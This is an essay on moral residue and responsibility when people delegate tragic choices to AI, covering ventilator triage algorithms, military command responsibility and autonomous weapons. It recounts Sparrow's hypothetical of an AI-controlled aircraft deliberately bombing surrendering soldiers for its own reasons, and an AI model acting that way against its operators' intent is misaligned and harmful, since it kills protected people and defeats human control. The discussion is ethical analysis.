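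Lisa Tessman distinguishes requirements that some other good can make up for from "non-negotiable" ones, whose violation imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear. As Danaher summarises her view, no single scale can measure the many kinds of value, and each person is unique, so Joan's survival cannot replace Peter. This explains why saving Joan doesn't settle Peter's claim. It does less to show that the doctor wronged him, since such a loss may have been impossible to prevent.

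Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, takes no position on whether genuine dilemmas exist. He thinks we deliberate as if every moral conflict has an answer, much as scientists assume that their theories will fit together. On his account, the doctor reproaches herself because she looked for an answer and did not find one. This explanation fits a doctor who lies awake going over the decision, but many doctors would be thinking less about their reasoning than about Peter.

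The case changes if Joan was likely to live and Peter was likely to die even on the ventilator. The doctor then had a conclusive reason to choose Joan. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Gardner's idea that an unmet reason is still a reason to do the next best thing may supply that step. The doctor could not give Peter the ventilator, but she could keep him comfortable, find a nurse to sit with him and telephone his wife in time. She would have failed him if she did none of this because the choice had been easy.

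The two sides disagree about guilt, but both accept that the doctor may appropriately feel bad and may owe Peter's family something, which is all that moral residue requires.

### Moral residue in hospitals

Clinicians came to the term "moral residue" differently, through the study of moral distress. In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton described "moral distress" in nurses who believed they knew the right thing to do but whose institutions made it nearly impossible to do it. Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric later described how this distress rises during a case and falls when the case ends, but not all the way back to its earlier level. The distress that remains is moral residue. In the next such case, distress starts from a higher level and reaches a higher peak, a pattern they called the "crescendo effect".

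Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist at Johns Hopkins, uses the term more broadly in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Undark. He defines moral residue as the emotional echo or sense of responsibility that persists after a justified decision, because no option fully satisfied the competing obligations. This is close to what Marcus and Williams meant and further from what Jameton meant. The doctor who chose Joan did what she thought best, and nobody stopped her, so she has moral residue in Schiavi's sense but did not have moral distress in Jameton's. A nurse who was sure that Peter should have had the ventilator, and had to watch him die, would have had both.

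The crescendo effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and Hamric proposed it as a model, drawing on clinical experience and earlier work on moral distress. Schiavi reports the effect as a fact and gives no data. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians through many cases and measure their distress before and after each one. A single survey could not do this, because heavier duties might explain why long-serving nurses were more distressed than new ones, and if they were less distressed, the worst affected might already have left. But if the effect is real, a hospital that makes the same few doctors choose between patients all winter is harming them, and it has a reason to look for another way of choosing.

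### Danaher's case for delegation

Danaher thinks a machine could be that other way. His argument has three claims:

- Moral choices are often tragic, meaning that obligations or values conflict in a way no decision can resolve, so that any choice leaves a remainder.
- People cope with tragic choices by illusionism, delegation or responsibilisation, all of which have benefits and costs.
- Autonomous machines make delegation cheaper, which gives us some reason to use it more and to welcome the responsibility gaps that result.

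He doesn't think he has to settle the debate about dilemmas first. It is enough if choices seem tragic to people, or if people are unsure whether they are, because either would leave them with the same burden. This saves him a long argument but leaves him open to an objection. If the doctor's guilt rests on a mistake, colleagues who help her see the mistake might relieve her just as well as a machine could.

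Illusionism means persuading ourselves that a choice was not tragic. The doctor might calculate that Joan stood to gain slightly more years of healthy life and tell herself that this settled everything. This would spare her distress and help her keep making decisions. But she would have to deceive herself, and the illusion might collapse after the tenth patient. Danaher counts the philosophical arguments against the existence of moral dilemmas as sophisticated illusionism. McConnell could fairly object that this assumes the arguments fail.

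Delegation means getting someone or something else to choose. The doctor can pass the decision to a committee that has more expertise or is less attached to the patients. Danaher also points out that delegation settles disputes. He borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an authority serves people by reasoning on their behalf. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can accept an arbitrator's decision, and two families who disagree about a ventilator might do the same. But delegation can concentrate the burden on a few people, who suffer more as a result. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral judgments.

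The doctor who decides for herself and lives with the consequences is practising responsibilisation, which is honest and exercises her moral judgment. But she may suffer for years, and people who would have chosen Peter may blame her for how she resolved an impossible conflict. Danaher thinks we are too quick to blame in general, and he adds Madeleine Elish's worry about moral crumple zones, in which blame falls on users who had little control over a machine.

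Machines change this balance because they do not suffer after a night of triage, as committee members may. Danaher argues that we get this benefit only if we also accept that no human is responsible for the machine's choice. If the hospital held the doctor responsible, she would bear the burden again. Much of the relief comes beforehand, when she and everyone else stop expecting her to make such choices.

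He limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to think are reliable and take account of the moral trade-offs. He also warns against delegating so much that people get no practice making hard decisions, and says the argument would not apply to a machine that could suffer.

### Four criticisms Danaher answers

The hospital may not need an algorithm, since a coin can't suffer from the decision either. Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky have defended lotteries for cases where the claims are evenly balanced and time is short. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often right, and adds that computers can help run large ones. But he thinks other choices, such as how to divide a budget among hospitals, require someone or something to weigh many considerations.

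If Joan and Peter have equal claims to treatment, tossing a coin costs less than using an algorithm, and both families can see how it works. An algorithm is most useful when their claims are unequal, because it can take the differences into account. But that is also when its choice most needs a justification, because Peter's family can ask why it weighed the differences as it did.

Danaher also considers an objection from Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the outcome. In Danaher's version of the case, hospital managers have to divide resources among treatments for different illnesses. They would be responsible if they did it themselves, so it is hard to see why buying a machine to do it should relieve them of responsibility. Danaher gives three answers. The decision to delegate is at some distance from the tragic choice, and may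 be blameless even if the choice is not. People who understand how tragic such choices are should be slower to blame anyone for delegating them. And perhaps nobody should be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not a machine made it.

Other critics worry about "agency laundering", in which people use a machine to obscure their own part in an outcome. Alan Rubel and colleagues cite Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its advertising system when antisemitic ads appeared. Danaher replies that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, there is nothing of value to launder. To stop people abusing the excuse, he wants institutions to hold open discussions beforehand about whether a choice really is tragic. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate those harmed.

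His reply covers the choice between Joan and Peter, but not necessarily the shortage that forced it. Philosophers distinguish dilemmas that the world imposes on people from those they bring on themselves by doing wrong. If the hospital's managers ignored three warnings that they needed more ventilators, they should not be able to use the tragic choice that followed as an excuse. An algorithm that chooses smoothly every time might make the shortage easier to overlook.

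The remaining criticism is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Research on COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, led to proofs that several attractive definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues welcome the fact that algorithms expose such conflicts. A doctor can tell herself that she considered everything without stating exactly how much a patient's age counted, which a programmer may have to do.

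Danaher accepts that this can happen, but replies that designers can also build systems that are as vague about their trade-offs as people are. He thinks opacity is sometimes an advantage because it spares people the burden. That view is hard to reconcile with his requirement that users be confident the system accounts for the trade-offs. A hospital could compare an opaque system's choices with those of experienced doctors, but agreement on the usual cases would not show how the system weighs the trade-offs in an unusual one.

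### What the patient is owed

Danaher is mainly concerned with the burden on whoever decides, while Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), is more concerned with the person the decision is about. She argues that Peter is entitled to what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is due to people simply because they are human moral agents. When a decision is this grave, somebody has to understand what it means for Peter's life, endorse it as their own judgment and tell him, which she calls bearing the moral weight. An algorithm cannot do this, so Peter loses something even if every doctor in the hospital would have chosen Joan.

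Her complaint therefore differs from Matthias's, which concerned harmful outcomes. She thinks the loss is worse in relationships that already have their own duties, such as those between a doctor and a patient or a judge and a defendant.

Susienka also objects that algorithms judge people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few respects. Her claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability is too strong, because the doctor's own estimate of Peter's chances rests on what happened to earlier patients. But the doctor can also examine Peter, notice how he differs from those patients and take responsibility for applying the estimate to him.

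When two patients have equal claims, a doctor can decide that a coin toss is the fairest method, explain this to Peter's wife, and bear the moral weight that the coin cannot. She could seemingly endorse an algorithm's score in the same way. Susienka agrees that this looks like a reasonable compromise, but doubts that it would last, because tired staff under pressure to be efficient would seldom override the score. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning that people in this position may become moral crumple zones. Committees can have the same problem, because the weight may be spread so thinly that no member feels it.

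Susienka's account fits the ventilator decision less well than some other medical decisions, because she chose cases that allow time for thought, such as whether to cover a life-saving treatment, while a doctor in intensive care may have only minutes. She also concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that some people may prefer it because human officials have been biased against them. If Peter belongs to a group that doctors have often neglected, he might reasonably prefer a fair score to a prejudiced doctor who feels the full weight of her decision. Susienka would let public debate settle which decisions carry a right to a human decision-maker.

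Susienka thinks delegation also harms the people who delegate. Someone who has to apply a rule to a particular person keeps having to ask whether the rule is right. A doctor who tells a disabled patient that his disability lowered his score may begin to doubt the scoring. Danaher partly agrees, since he also worries that moral judgment will wither. He would preserve it by delegating less often, but Susienka thinks we need it most in the gravest cases.

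Schiavi argues in Undark that an AI agent can produce reasons for what it did and imitate regret, but cannot truly bear a penalty, repair the damage, apologise or ask for forgiveness. He calls this the "moral remainder problem" and wants every agent to have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises a defined range of actions and stays answerable even if the agent goes beyond it. That person carries the moral remainder and must have the power to stop the agent without being penalised. For a ventilator algorithm, this might be the hospital's medical director, who authorises it to rank adults with failing lungs and requires it to refer ties to a doctor.

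Schiavi is surely right that the algorithm cannot apologise to Peter's wife, but this does not show that the director must. Danaher agrees that present machines cannot be responsible, and concludes that sometimes nobody should be. Schiavi needs a further reason for assigning the moral remainder to a person, and Susienka offers one. If Peter was entitled to have somebody take his case seriously, and a machine cannot, that is a reason to find a person who can.

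### Whether the residue disappears or moves

Suppose the director approved the algorithm in the spring after careful tests. In December it gives Joan 71 points and Peter 69, so Joan is treated and Peter dies. Danaher's answers to Di Nucci are good reasons not to blame the director, but they don't show that nothing remains, because on Danaher's own account a tragic choice leaves a moral remainder however well we make it. He even grants that choosing between delegation and responsibilisation is a kind of tragic choice. Delegation may reduce blame and distress, but it doesn't meet Peter's claim to treatment.

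Some of the residue moves to the director. She is the one who can explain why two points were enough, and why the score counts kidney function but not whether a patient has young children. She can also feel agent-regret, as the manager who approved the sepsis system can. Unlike the doctor in the original case, she never had to look at both patients and pick one.

The doctor at the bedside also keeps some of the moral residue. She didn't choose Joan, so she has no choice of her own to second-guess, but she is still Peter's doctor, and someone has to tell him he wasn't chosen. If she thinks the score was wrong and hospital rules forbid her to override it, she is in the position of Jameton's nurses. She would then avoid the residue of a hard choice but suffer moral distress instead. A hospital that wants to protect its staff should find out which is worse before it buys the system.

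How much the director will feel is unclear. Her rule may decide hundreds of cases, and if each one troubled her, she would be as badly off as Danaher's content moderators. She may just as easily feel very little, because she sees the deaths only as a total in a monthly report. Experiments would have to show how far delegating to a machine relieves people of guilt. But Peter's family is owed just as much even if the director feels nothing. An opaque system would give them a second unmet claim, because nobody could tell them why he scored 69.

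A lottery also moves the moral residue to whoever decided to hold it. Unlike with an algorithm, that person can give the family a complete explanation in a sentence or two, and the family can check that the draw was fair.

The director can also do things that the doctor could not do that night. Marcus's practical lesson from moral dilemmas was that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer arise. The director can change the scoring, arrange to borrow equipment from other hospitals or press for another ventilator. She is more likely to do so if she learns about Peter by name, which the hospital could ensure by sending her the file of every patient the algorithm turns down.

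## Commanders held responsible for their troops' crimes

The hospital director never chose between Joan and Peter, but she had authority over the program that did. Military officers have long been in a similar position, because they give general orders that others carry out, often out of their sight. The legal doctrine of command responsibility holds a commander liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine is a possible model for people who delegate to AI systems, but courts developed it for human soldiers and have never quite agreed on how much a commander must have known or been able to do.

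### Yamashita and the duty to control

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before American troops landed. Over the following months Japanese forces killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila, and starved and murdered prisoners. After he surrendered, the Americans tried him before a military commission of five generals, none of whom was a lawyer.

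The prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing in his duty to control his troops and so permitting them to commit atrocities, not with ordering the crimes. They listed 123 incidents. He testified that he had known nothing about them. He had been in the mountains of northern Luzon, American attacks had cut most of his communications, and he had ordered his forces to leave Manila. Naval troops who stayed behind did much of the killing there, and they had come under his command only late in the campaign and only for fighting on land. The prosecution replied that he must have known about so many crimes over so wide an area. In December 1945 the commission found that he had failed to provide the control the circumstances required, without expressly finding that he had known about the crimes, and sentenced him to hang.

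The US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority in February 1946, by six votes to two. Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned for the majority that the law of war exists largely to protect civilians and prisoners, and that it would fail if the commander of an invading army could go unpunished for neglecting to control his troops. He concluded that a commander has a duty to take whatever measures are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect them. The majority held that the charge described a breach of this duty, but it declined to review the evidence of what Yamashita had done or could have done, leaving that to the commission.

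Justice Frank Murphy dissented because nobody had charged Yamashita with taking part in the crimes, ordering them or even knowing about them. As Murphy read the charge, the Americans had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and were now condemning him for not having controlled them. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected mainly to the trial. The commission had admitted hearsay and written statements from people the defence could not question, and it had refused the defence more time after the prosecutors added 59 incidents at the last moment. Rutledge also thought it alien to American law to attribute mass guilt to an individual, especially when nobody had shown that he took part in the crimes or knowingly failed to stop them.

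A week later the U.S. Supreme Court turned down a similar petition from General Masaharu Homma in *Application of Homma* (1946). Justice Murphy dissented, warning that "a procession of judicial lynchings" might follow. The Army hanged Yamashita that month.

Lawyers still disagree about what Yamashita's case established. Smidt (2000), in *Yamashita, Medina, and Beyond*, associates it with the rule that a commander is liable if he "knew or should have known" of the crimes, though the charge did not use those words. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and the Doctrine of Command Responsibility* reports a lasting complaint that the post-war tribunals made up the law after the event, and credits the military lawyer Hays Parks with rebutting it by showing how old the doctrine was. Murphy's objection is harder to answer because, however old the duty is, a commander may have lost the means to fulfil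 it. Stone's words "within his power" would protect such a commander only if a court examined what power he had, and the Supreme Court did not.

### Medina and actual knowledge

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Their commander, Captain Ernest Medina, spent most of the morning about 150 metres outside the village, in radio contact with his platoons. Three years later a court-martial tried him for the deaths his men had caused and for killing a woman himself, which he said he did in self-defence.

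The Army's own manual held a commander responsible if he knew, or should have known from reports or other means, that his troops were committing war crimes. The judge, Kenneth Howard, applied a narrower rule. He instructed the jury of officers that Medina must actually have known what his men were doing and wrongfully failed to act. To convict him of involuntary manslaughter, they had to find four things:

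- At least a hundred Vietnamese people were dead.
- Their deaths resulted from Medina's failure to control his men after he had learned that they were killing noncombatants.
- This failure was culpably negligent.
- The killings were unlawful.

Smidt explains that Howard chose this rule because the Army had charged Medina under American military law rather than the international law of war. Under American military law, a person who fails in a duty to stop a crime becomes a party to it only if he intends his inaction to encourage the criminals and it does encourage them. Howard reasoned that a commander who knows of the killing and does nothing shows his men that he wants it to continue. He can't be showing them that if he doesn't know about the killing.

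The case therefore depended on what Medina knew and when. According to Howard's summary of the evidence, the prosecution argued that Medina's order to save ammunition showed he knew early on that nobody was shooting at his men. It also relied on what he could see and hear and on a conversation with Sergeant Minh, his Vietnamese interpreter. The defence replied that Medina had not expected women and children to be in the village that morning and thought the few bodies he saw were victims of the artillery and helicopters. It attributed some of the gunfire to the men's orders to kill the livestock. It also said that Medina ordered a ceasefire when he realised his men were out of control, but that by then it was too late.

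The timing of the killings made the prosecution's task difficult. Lieutenant William Calley's men shot the largest group of villagers, in a ditch, at about 9.15. The prosecution argued that Medina learned of the killings between 9.30 and 10.30, if not earlier, and he said that he gave the order to stop at 10.25. Jurors who were sure only that he knew by the later times would have struggled to find a hundred deaths that he could still have prevented.

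Eckhardt (2000), the chief prosecutor, reports in *My Lai* that a polygraph examiner believed Medina when he denied ordering the killings, but not when he denied knowing about them before 9.30. The jury could not see these results. Polygraphs are a poor guide to what a person knew, so the results cannot settle whether Medina knew by then.

Medina's lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, asked the jurors, all veterans of Vietnam, what they would have done in Medina's place. They acquitted him, and Time's *Medina Goes Free* reported that the vote was thought to be unanimous. Under Howard's instructions, the verdict meant that the prosecution had not proved its case, which did not establish that Medina had commanded well. Eckhardt points out that Medina had ordered his men to burn the houses and poison the wells but told them nothing about protecting civilians who might be there.

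The prosecution itself accepted that a commander can be responsible without being a criminal. Its brief, which Digital History reproduces, quoted an Army manual under which the commander alone is responsible for everything his unit does or fails to do. The brief added that he is criminally responsible only if he knowingly takes part in his men's crimes or knowingly fails to stop them when he could.

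### The rule in the treaties

Two later treaties tried to settle the doctrine. Additional Protocol I (1977) supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the Rome Statute (1998) set up the International Criminal Court. Article 86 of the Protocol and Article 28 of the Statute differ in their wording, but both require three things once a subordinate has committed a crime:

- **A superior and a subordinate.** The commander must have effective control, which courts understand as the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. Rank alone is not enough, and a person without formal rank can have such control.
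- **Knowledge.** Under the Protocol, the superior must have known of the crime or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. Under the Statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or, in the circumstances, should have known. A civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.
- **Failure to act.** The Protocol requires all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach, and the Statute requires "all necessary and reasonable measures". The Statute also expects a commander to refer crimes to the authorities who can investigate and prosecute them.

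The knowledge requirement caused the most trouble. Eckhardt notes that many delegates who negotiated the Protocol thought "should have known" was too broad, because it would let courts decide after the event what a commander ought to have known. The Protocol's wording requires that some specific information had reached him. In his 1973 article, partly reproduced on the website Battle of Manila, Parks also treated knowledge as essential, but he counted having the means of knowledge as knowledge. A commander who never opens his reports would therefore find it hard to plead ignorance.

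### Bemba and the distant commander

Jean-Pierre Bemba was president of the MLC, a Congolese political party with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. They stayed for four and a half months. On 21 March 2016 three judges of the International Criminal Court unanimously convicted Bemba, as a military commander, of murders, rapes and pillaging that his soldiers committed there. They later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

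Bemba responded to the reports of crimes by setting up an inquiry and a commission, sending a mission to the town of Sibut, and writing to the United Nations representative in the country. The trial judges thought this grossly inadequate for a man who controlled the MLC's money, could discipline its soldiers and eventually ordered them home. They also thought he had acted mainly to protect the MLC's reputation.

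On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that some of the crimes lay outside the charges, and that the trial judges had been unreasonable in assessing the measures he took. They stressed that Article 28 does not impose strict liability (International Criminal Court, 2018). A commander need not take every conceivable measure, and may consider the effect on his military operations and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. The court must identify what he should have done in the circumstances, because judges can always think of another measure in hindsight.

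The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country. His investigators depended partly on the local authorities, and the trial judges had not addressed evidence that he had asked that country's prime minister for an international inquiry. The majority also thought that wanting to protect his army's name did not make the measures he took less adequate. In its view, he could be blamed for an independent inquiry's failings only if they were serious, he knew about them, and he had the practical means and the authority to correct them.

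A commentary published by International Justice Monitor (2018) reports that Bemba's acquittal drew harsh criticism, including from the two dissenting judges. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* disputes the majority's claim that Bemba's motives had influenced the trial judges' whole assessment, and says that motives can help to show whether a measure was reasonable. It also argues that the majority left important questions about remote command unanswered.

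The majority was right to ask for specific measures, since otherwise any commander whose troops commit crimes will seem to have done too little. Its reasoning about distance is weaker. Being abroad made it harder for Bemba to question witnesses, but it is not clear why distance would have made it harder to withdraw the troops, which he eventually did. And while Yamashita's enemies had taken away much of his control, some of the limits on Bemba's control came from his own decision to send troops somewhere he could not easily supervise them.

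### The troops' crime or the commander's neglect

These cases leave unclear whether a commander is guilty of his troops' crimes or of a separate offence. Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for crimes" their forces commit, and the court originally convicted Bemba of murder and rape, though he had not personally committed either. On one view, a commander in his position is literally guilty of those crimes, because he shares in them by letting them happen. On the other, he is guilty of neglect of duty, and his troops' crimes show how serious that neglect was. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the second view in 2005, in the case of the Bosnian commander Sefer Halilović.

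One argument for treating command responsibility as neglect of duty, rather than guilt for the troops' crimes, is that murderers intend to kill and a careless commander does not. Holding commanders guilty of the crimes themselves is also hard to justify when they learn of a massacre afterwards and fail to punish it, because that failure cannot have caused the deaths. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires the crimes to result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly, so prosecutors have to connect them with some earlier failure.

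But "neglect" seems too mild for an officer who listens to a massacre on the radio and does nothing. He could order his troops to stop, and they may take his silence for approval, as Howard reasoned about Medina. German law therefore punishes a commander who knowingly lets his subordinates commit a crime as it would punish the perpetrator, and makes careless supervision a separate, lesser offence. This seems the best answer to the dispute, because what a commander has done depends on his state of mind.

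The distinction also matters for AI. Liability for sharing in someone else's crime requires another offender, whereas legislators could in principle punish a commander for his own neglect without one.

### An officer with an AI system

Suppose a colonel authorises an AI system that searches drone footage for fighters preparing an ambush. A lieutenant reviews each group of people it marks, and if he approves a strike, an artillery crew fires. The developers trained the system on footage from a city, where it worked well. The brigade then moves to a farming district, where men gather with tools before dawn to clear the irrigation ditches. On the ninth day the system marks one of these groups, the lieutenant approves a strike, and the shells kill eleven farmers.

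Unlike the lieutenant and the gunners, the system is not the colonel's subordinate, although in some respects she has more control over it than Yamashita had over the troops in Manila. She can switch it off, and it cannot ignore her out of anger or fear. But while she can tell a soldier not to fire on farmers and expect him to understand why, she needs somebody to adjust or retrain the system to change what it marks, and that person may be a contractor she cannot command.

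The doctrine fails because nobody below the colonel has committed a crime. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and the system has neither. The gunners and the lieutenant believed the targets were fighters. If the lieutenant had seen children in the footage and approved the attack anyway, he might have committed a crime, and a court could then ask whether the colonel knew or should have known about it. If the colonel knew that the men were farmers and ordered the attack, she would be directly liable, and a prosecutor would not need command responsibility. Command responsibility does not cover a case in which everybody acted in good faith and the software was wrong. The same would be true if the system had fired by itself.

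Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, nevertheless think the doctrine has a sound theoretical basis for assigning moral responsibility. In their version, a human is responsible because she supervises the AI as she would a subordinate. They are more worried about whether people can supervise AI well in practice, but do not think psychological evidence of this difficulty rules the idea out. This is a reasonable account of moral responsibility, since a person can have a duty to supervise something that has no conscience, but a prosecutor would still lack a crime committed by the subordinate.

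The knowledge requirement is also hard to apply to the colonel. If the system marks a thousand groups a month and is wrong about one in two hundred, she can expect about five mistakes a month but can't tell which marks will be wrong. Under Howard's instructions to the Medina jury, she would almost certainly be acquitted, because she never learned that a particular group were farmers until they were dead. The "should have known" standard is broader. If another brigade had reported that the system mistook farm tools for weapons, she would have had the kind of specific information the Protocol requires. Even so, the treaties refer to knowledge of a crime, and she would have known only about a likely error.

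She also cannot punish the system. Armies punish soldiers partly to deter others and partly to show the victims that somebody condemns what happened. Retraining the software does neither, though it may prevent the next mistake more reliably than a prison sentence would.

### Duties that carry over

Most of the commander's preventive duties still make sense. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler's 2026 chapter on military ethics, discusses a system that interprets behaviour correctly in cities and wrongly in the countryside. Filler holds that the machine has worked as designed, and that the human failed by trusting its certification without asking whether it suited the place.

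Under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders are expected to make sure their troops know their obligations. A colonel cannot teach the software its obligations, but she can train the lieutenant to recognise when its marks are unreliable and give him enough time to check them. Filler applies a similar standard to commanders, arguing that one who cannot explain when and why a system is likely to be reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

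Testing matters more with software than with soldiers, who have some sense of what a farmer looks like. The colonel should have run the system in the new district for a while without letting anyone fire on the targets it marked. Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. That duty falls directly on the colonel and the lieutenant, so it applies whether or not command responsibility does.

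The duty to report errors closely resembles the duty to report crimes, and is in one way more urgent. If a soldier murders a prisoner, we learn little about soldiers in other brigades, but if the system mistakes a spade for a rifle, every copy will probably do the same. The colonel should warn the other brigades and the developers, and preserve the records. Filler recommends tamper-proof logs, but distinguishes being able to trace a decision from being accountable for it. A log can show that the lieutenant approved the target after four seconds, but somebody still has to explain why he had so little time.

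Halting the system is the closest equivalent to withdrawing troops. The Bemba majority's rule about the least disruptive measure seems sensible here too. After a first near miss, the colonel might stop using the system in the hours before sunrise, or stop using it in the farming district but keep it on the main road. If she cannot say why it went wrong, she has little reason to expect such a limit to work and should switch it off. The majority's four questions about inquiries are also useful. If the army's review covers only whether the software met its specification, and she knows this and can widen the review, she is partly at fault for its narrow scope.

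Filler thinks commanders exercise most of their control before an operation, when they decide what a system may do and where, and can seldom stop it at the last second. This shifts some of the burden from the lieutenant to whoever authorised the system. Filler doesn't think a commander can avoid the burden by refusing to use AI, because an officer who rejects a more accurate system for a less accurate human procedure may cause civilian deaths to keep her own conscience clear. That is a fair point where the evidence for the system is good, but Filler also warns that armies competing for speed tend to field systems before they understand the systems' limits, in which case the evidence may not be good.

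### When the commander did nothing wrong

Suppose the colonel tested the system for three weeks among the farms, trained the lieutenant well and read every report. The system performed better than her human observers, but one misty morning it marked the eleven farmers. A criminal court could not convict her. Article 28 does not impose strict liability, and a new offence of negligent deployment would not cover her because she was not negligent.

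The army can still remove the commander. Eckhardt distinguishes criminal accountability from administrative, political and historical accountability, and administrative decisions need much less proof. Filler describes a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another because somebody on the bridge was negligent. The Navy relieves her of command because command and responsibility are inseparable. But Filler also holds that the services remove leaders for failing to build crews that can act responsibly without constant supervision, which is a fault. If the captain had trained her crew perfectly, the Navy might still want to replace her to keep sailors' and the public's trust in its captains. It should then say openly that it does not blame her. Otherwise she may become one of Elish's moral crumple zones, much as Yamashita did on Murphy's account.

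What the colonel should feel is a separate question. Filler argues that violence leaves a moral remainder even when it is justified, and that guilt and hesitation are signs that a leader takes this seriously. Filler fears that AI will let commanders feel both legally compliant and morally exonerated. That fear is reasonable, but if the colonel is not at fault, she is in the same position as the hospital manager and should feel agent-regret rather than guilt.

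Agent-regret may even fit the colonel better than it fits a commander whose soldiers commit murder. On Hart and Honoré's principle, when soldiers kill villagers against orders, their free choice comes between their commander and the deaths. The law can still hold him liable, since it was his job to control them, but the killing is theirs in a way it is not his. In the colonel's case, nobody made such a choice. The software cannot choose in the relevant sense, and the lieutenant approved the mark in good faith because of what she had given him to work with. So she may be more closely connected to the deaths than many commanders are to their troops' crimes, although the law of command responsibility does not cover her.

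Medina left the Army soon after his acquittal, as he had said he would. According to Time, he told reporters that he could no longer wear the uniform "with the same pride I had before". In 1988, he told the Associated Press that he had regrets about My Lai but no guilt, because he had not caused it. Even if we accept everything his defence said about that morning, he dismissed guilt too quickly, because he led the company there and told it what to destroy. Even after his acquittal, he had more to regret than someone who had only read about My Lai in a newspaper.

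If Kiener is right about strict answerability, the colonel also owes the farmers' families an explanation, and a court's decision not to prosecute her does not provide one. An army can compensate the families without accusing her of anything. After Bemba's acquittal ended the victims' claims to reparations in his case, for example, the International Criminal Court's Trust Fund for Victims said that it would help victims in the Central African Republic through a separate programme.

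## Officers who use weapons that choose their own targets

The colonel's system could only mark groups of people, so a lieutenant still had to approve each strike and gunners had to fire. An autonomous weapon can attack without anyone approving the strike or firing. The US Defense Department's definition, which Alexander (2025) quotes in *Conscientious Centaurs*, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A human "in the loop" decides on each attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it attacks by itself. When the human is "out of the loop", the weapon does everything from finding the target to firing at it.

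### Sparrow's trilemma

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the AI did this deliberately, not through a targeting error, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because killing them would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

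The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army took the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it will also make choices the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies want "smart" weapons because these weapons can choose their own targets. If the weapon really chooses, the officer's orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and she would be punished for a decision she did not control.

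The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment has to make it suffer in a way we would take seriously. Neglecting a robot's maintenance would not satisfy a dead soldier's family as punishment. A machine that could suffer as we do would be a moral person whose death mattered as much as a human soldier's, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

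Sparrow also holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin. He allows for accidents, but not for a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible, and he makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair to the people they may kill, or to the commander if the army insists on blaming her.

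He doesn't expect human approval to solve the problem for long. Battles are getting faster, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its overseer, so armies will be tempted to do without the overseer. The problem may remain even where a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot whose screen shows only icons that an AI has labelled friend or foe relies on the AI for the most important judgement.

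The trilemma depends on a demanding idea of choice. As Champagne and Tonkens (2013) note in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, it applies only to machines independent enough to set their own ends but unable to feel pain or pleasure. A drone that mistakes a white flag for a rifle has failed at the task people gave it, not set itself a new end, so the comparison with artillery still holds.

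Sparrow wants somebody to be responsible because, he says, the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. A commander can tell them this without deserving punishment. So even if the trilemma shows that nobody is to blame, somebody could still answer to the relatives.

### What the commander is responsible for

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison against him in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into massacres. The children's partial independence does not excuse Kony. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets them go out alone is negligent. An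 officer who sends out a weapon that is not quite competent to do the job is responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

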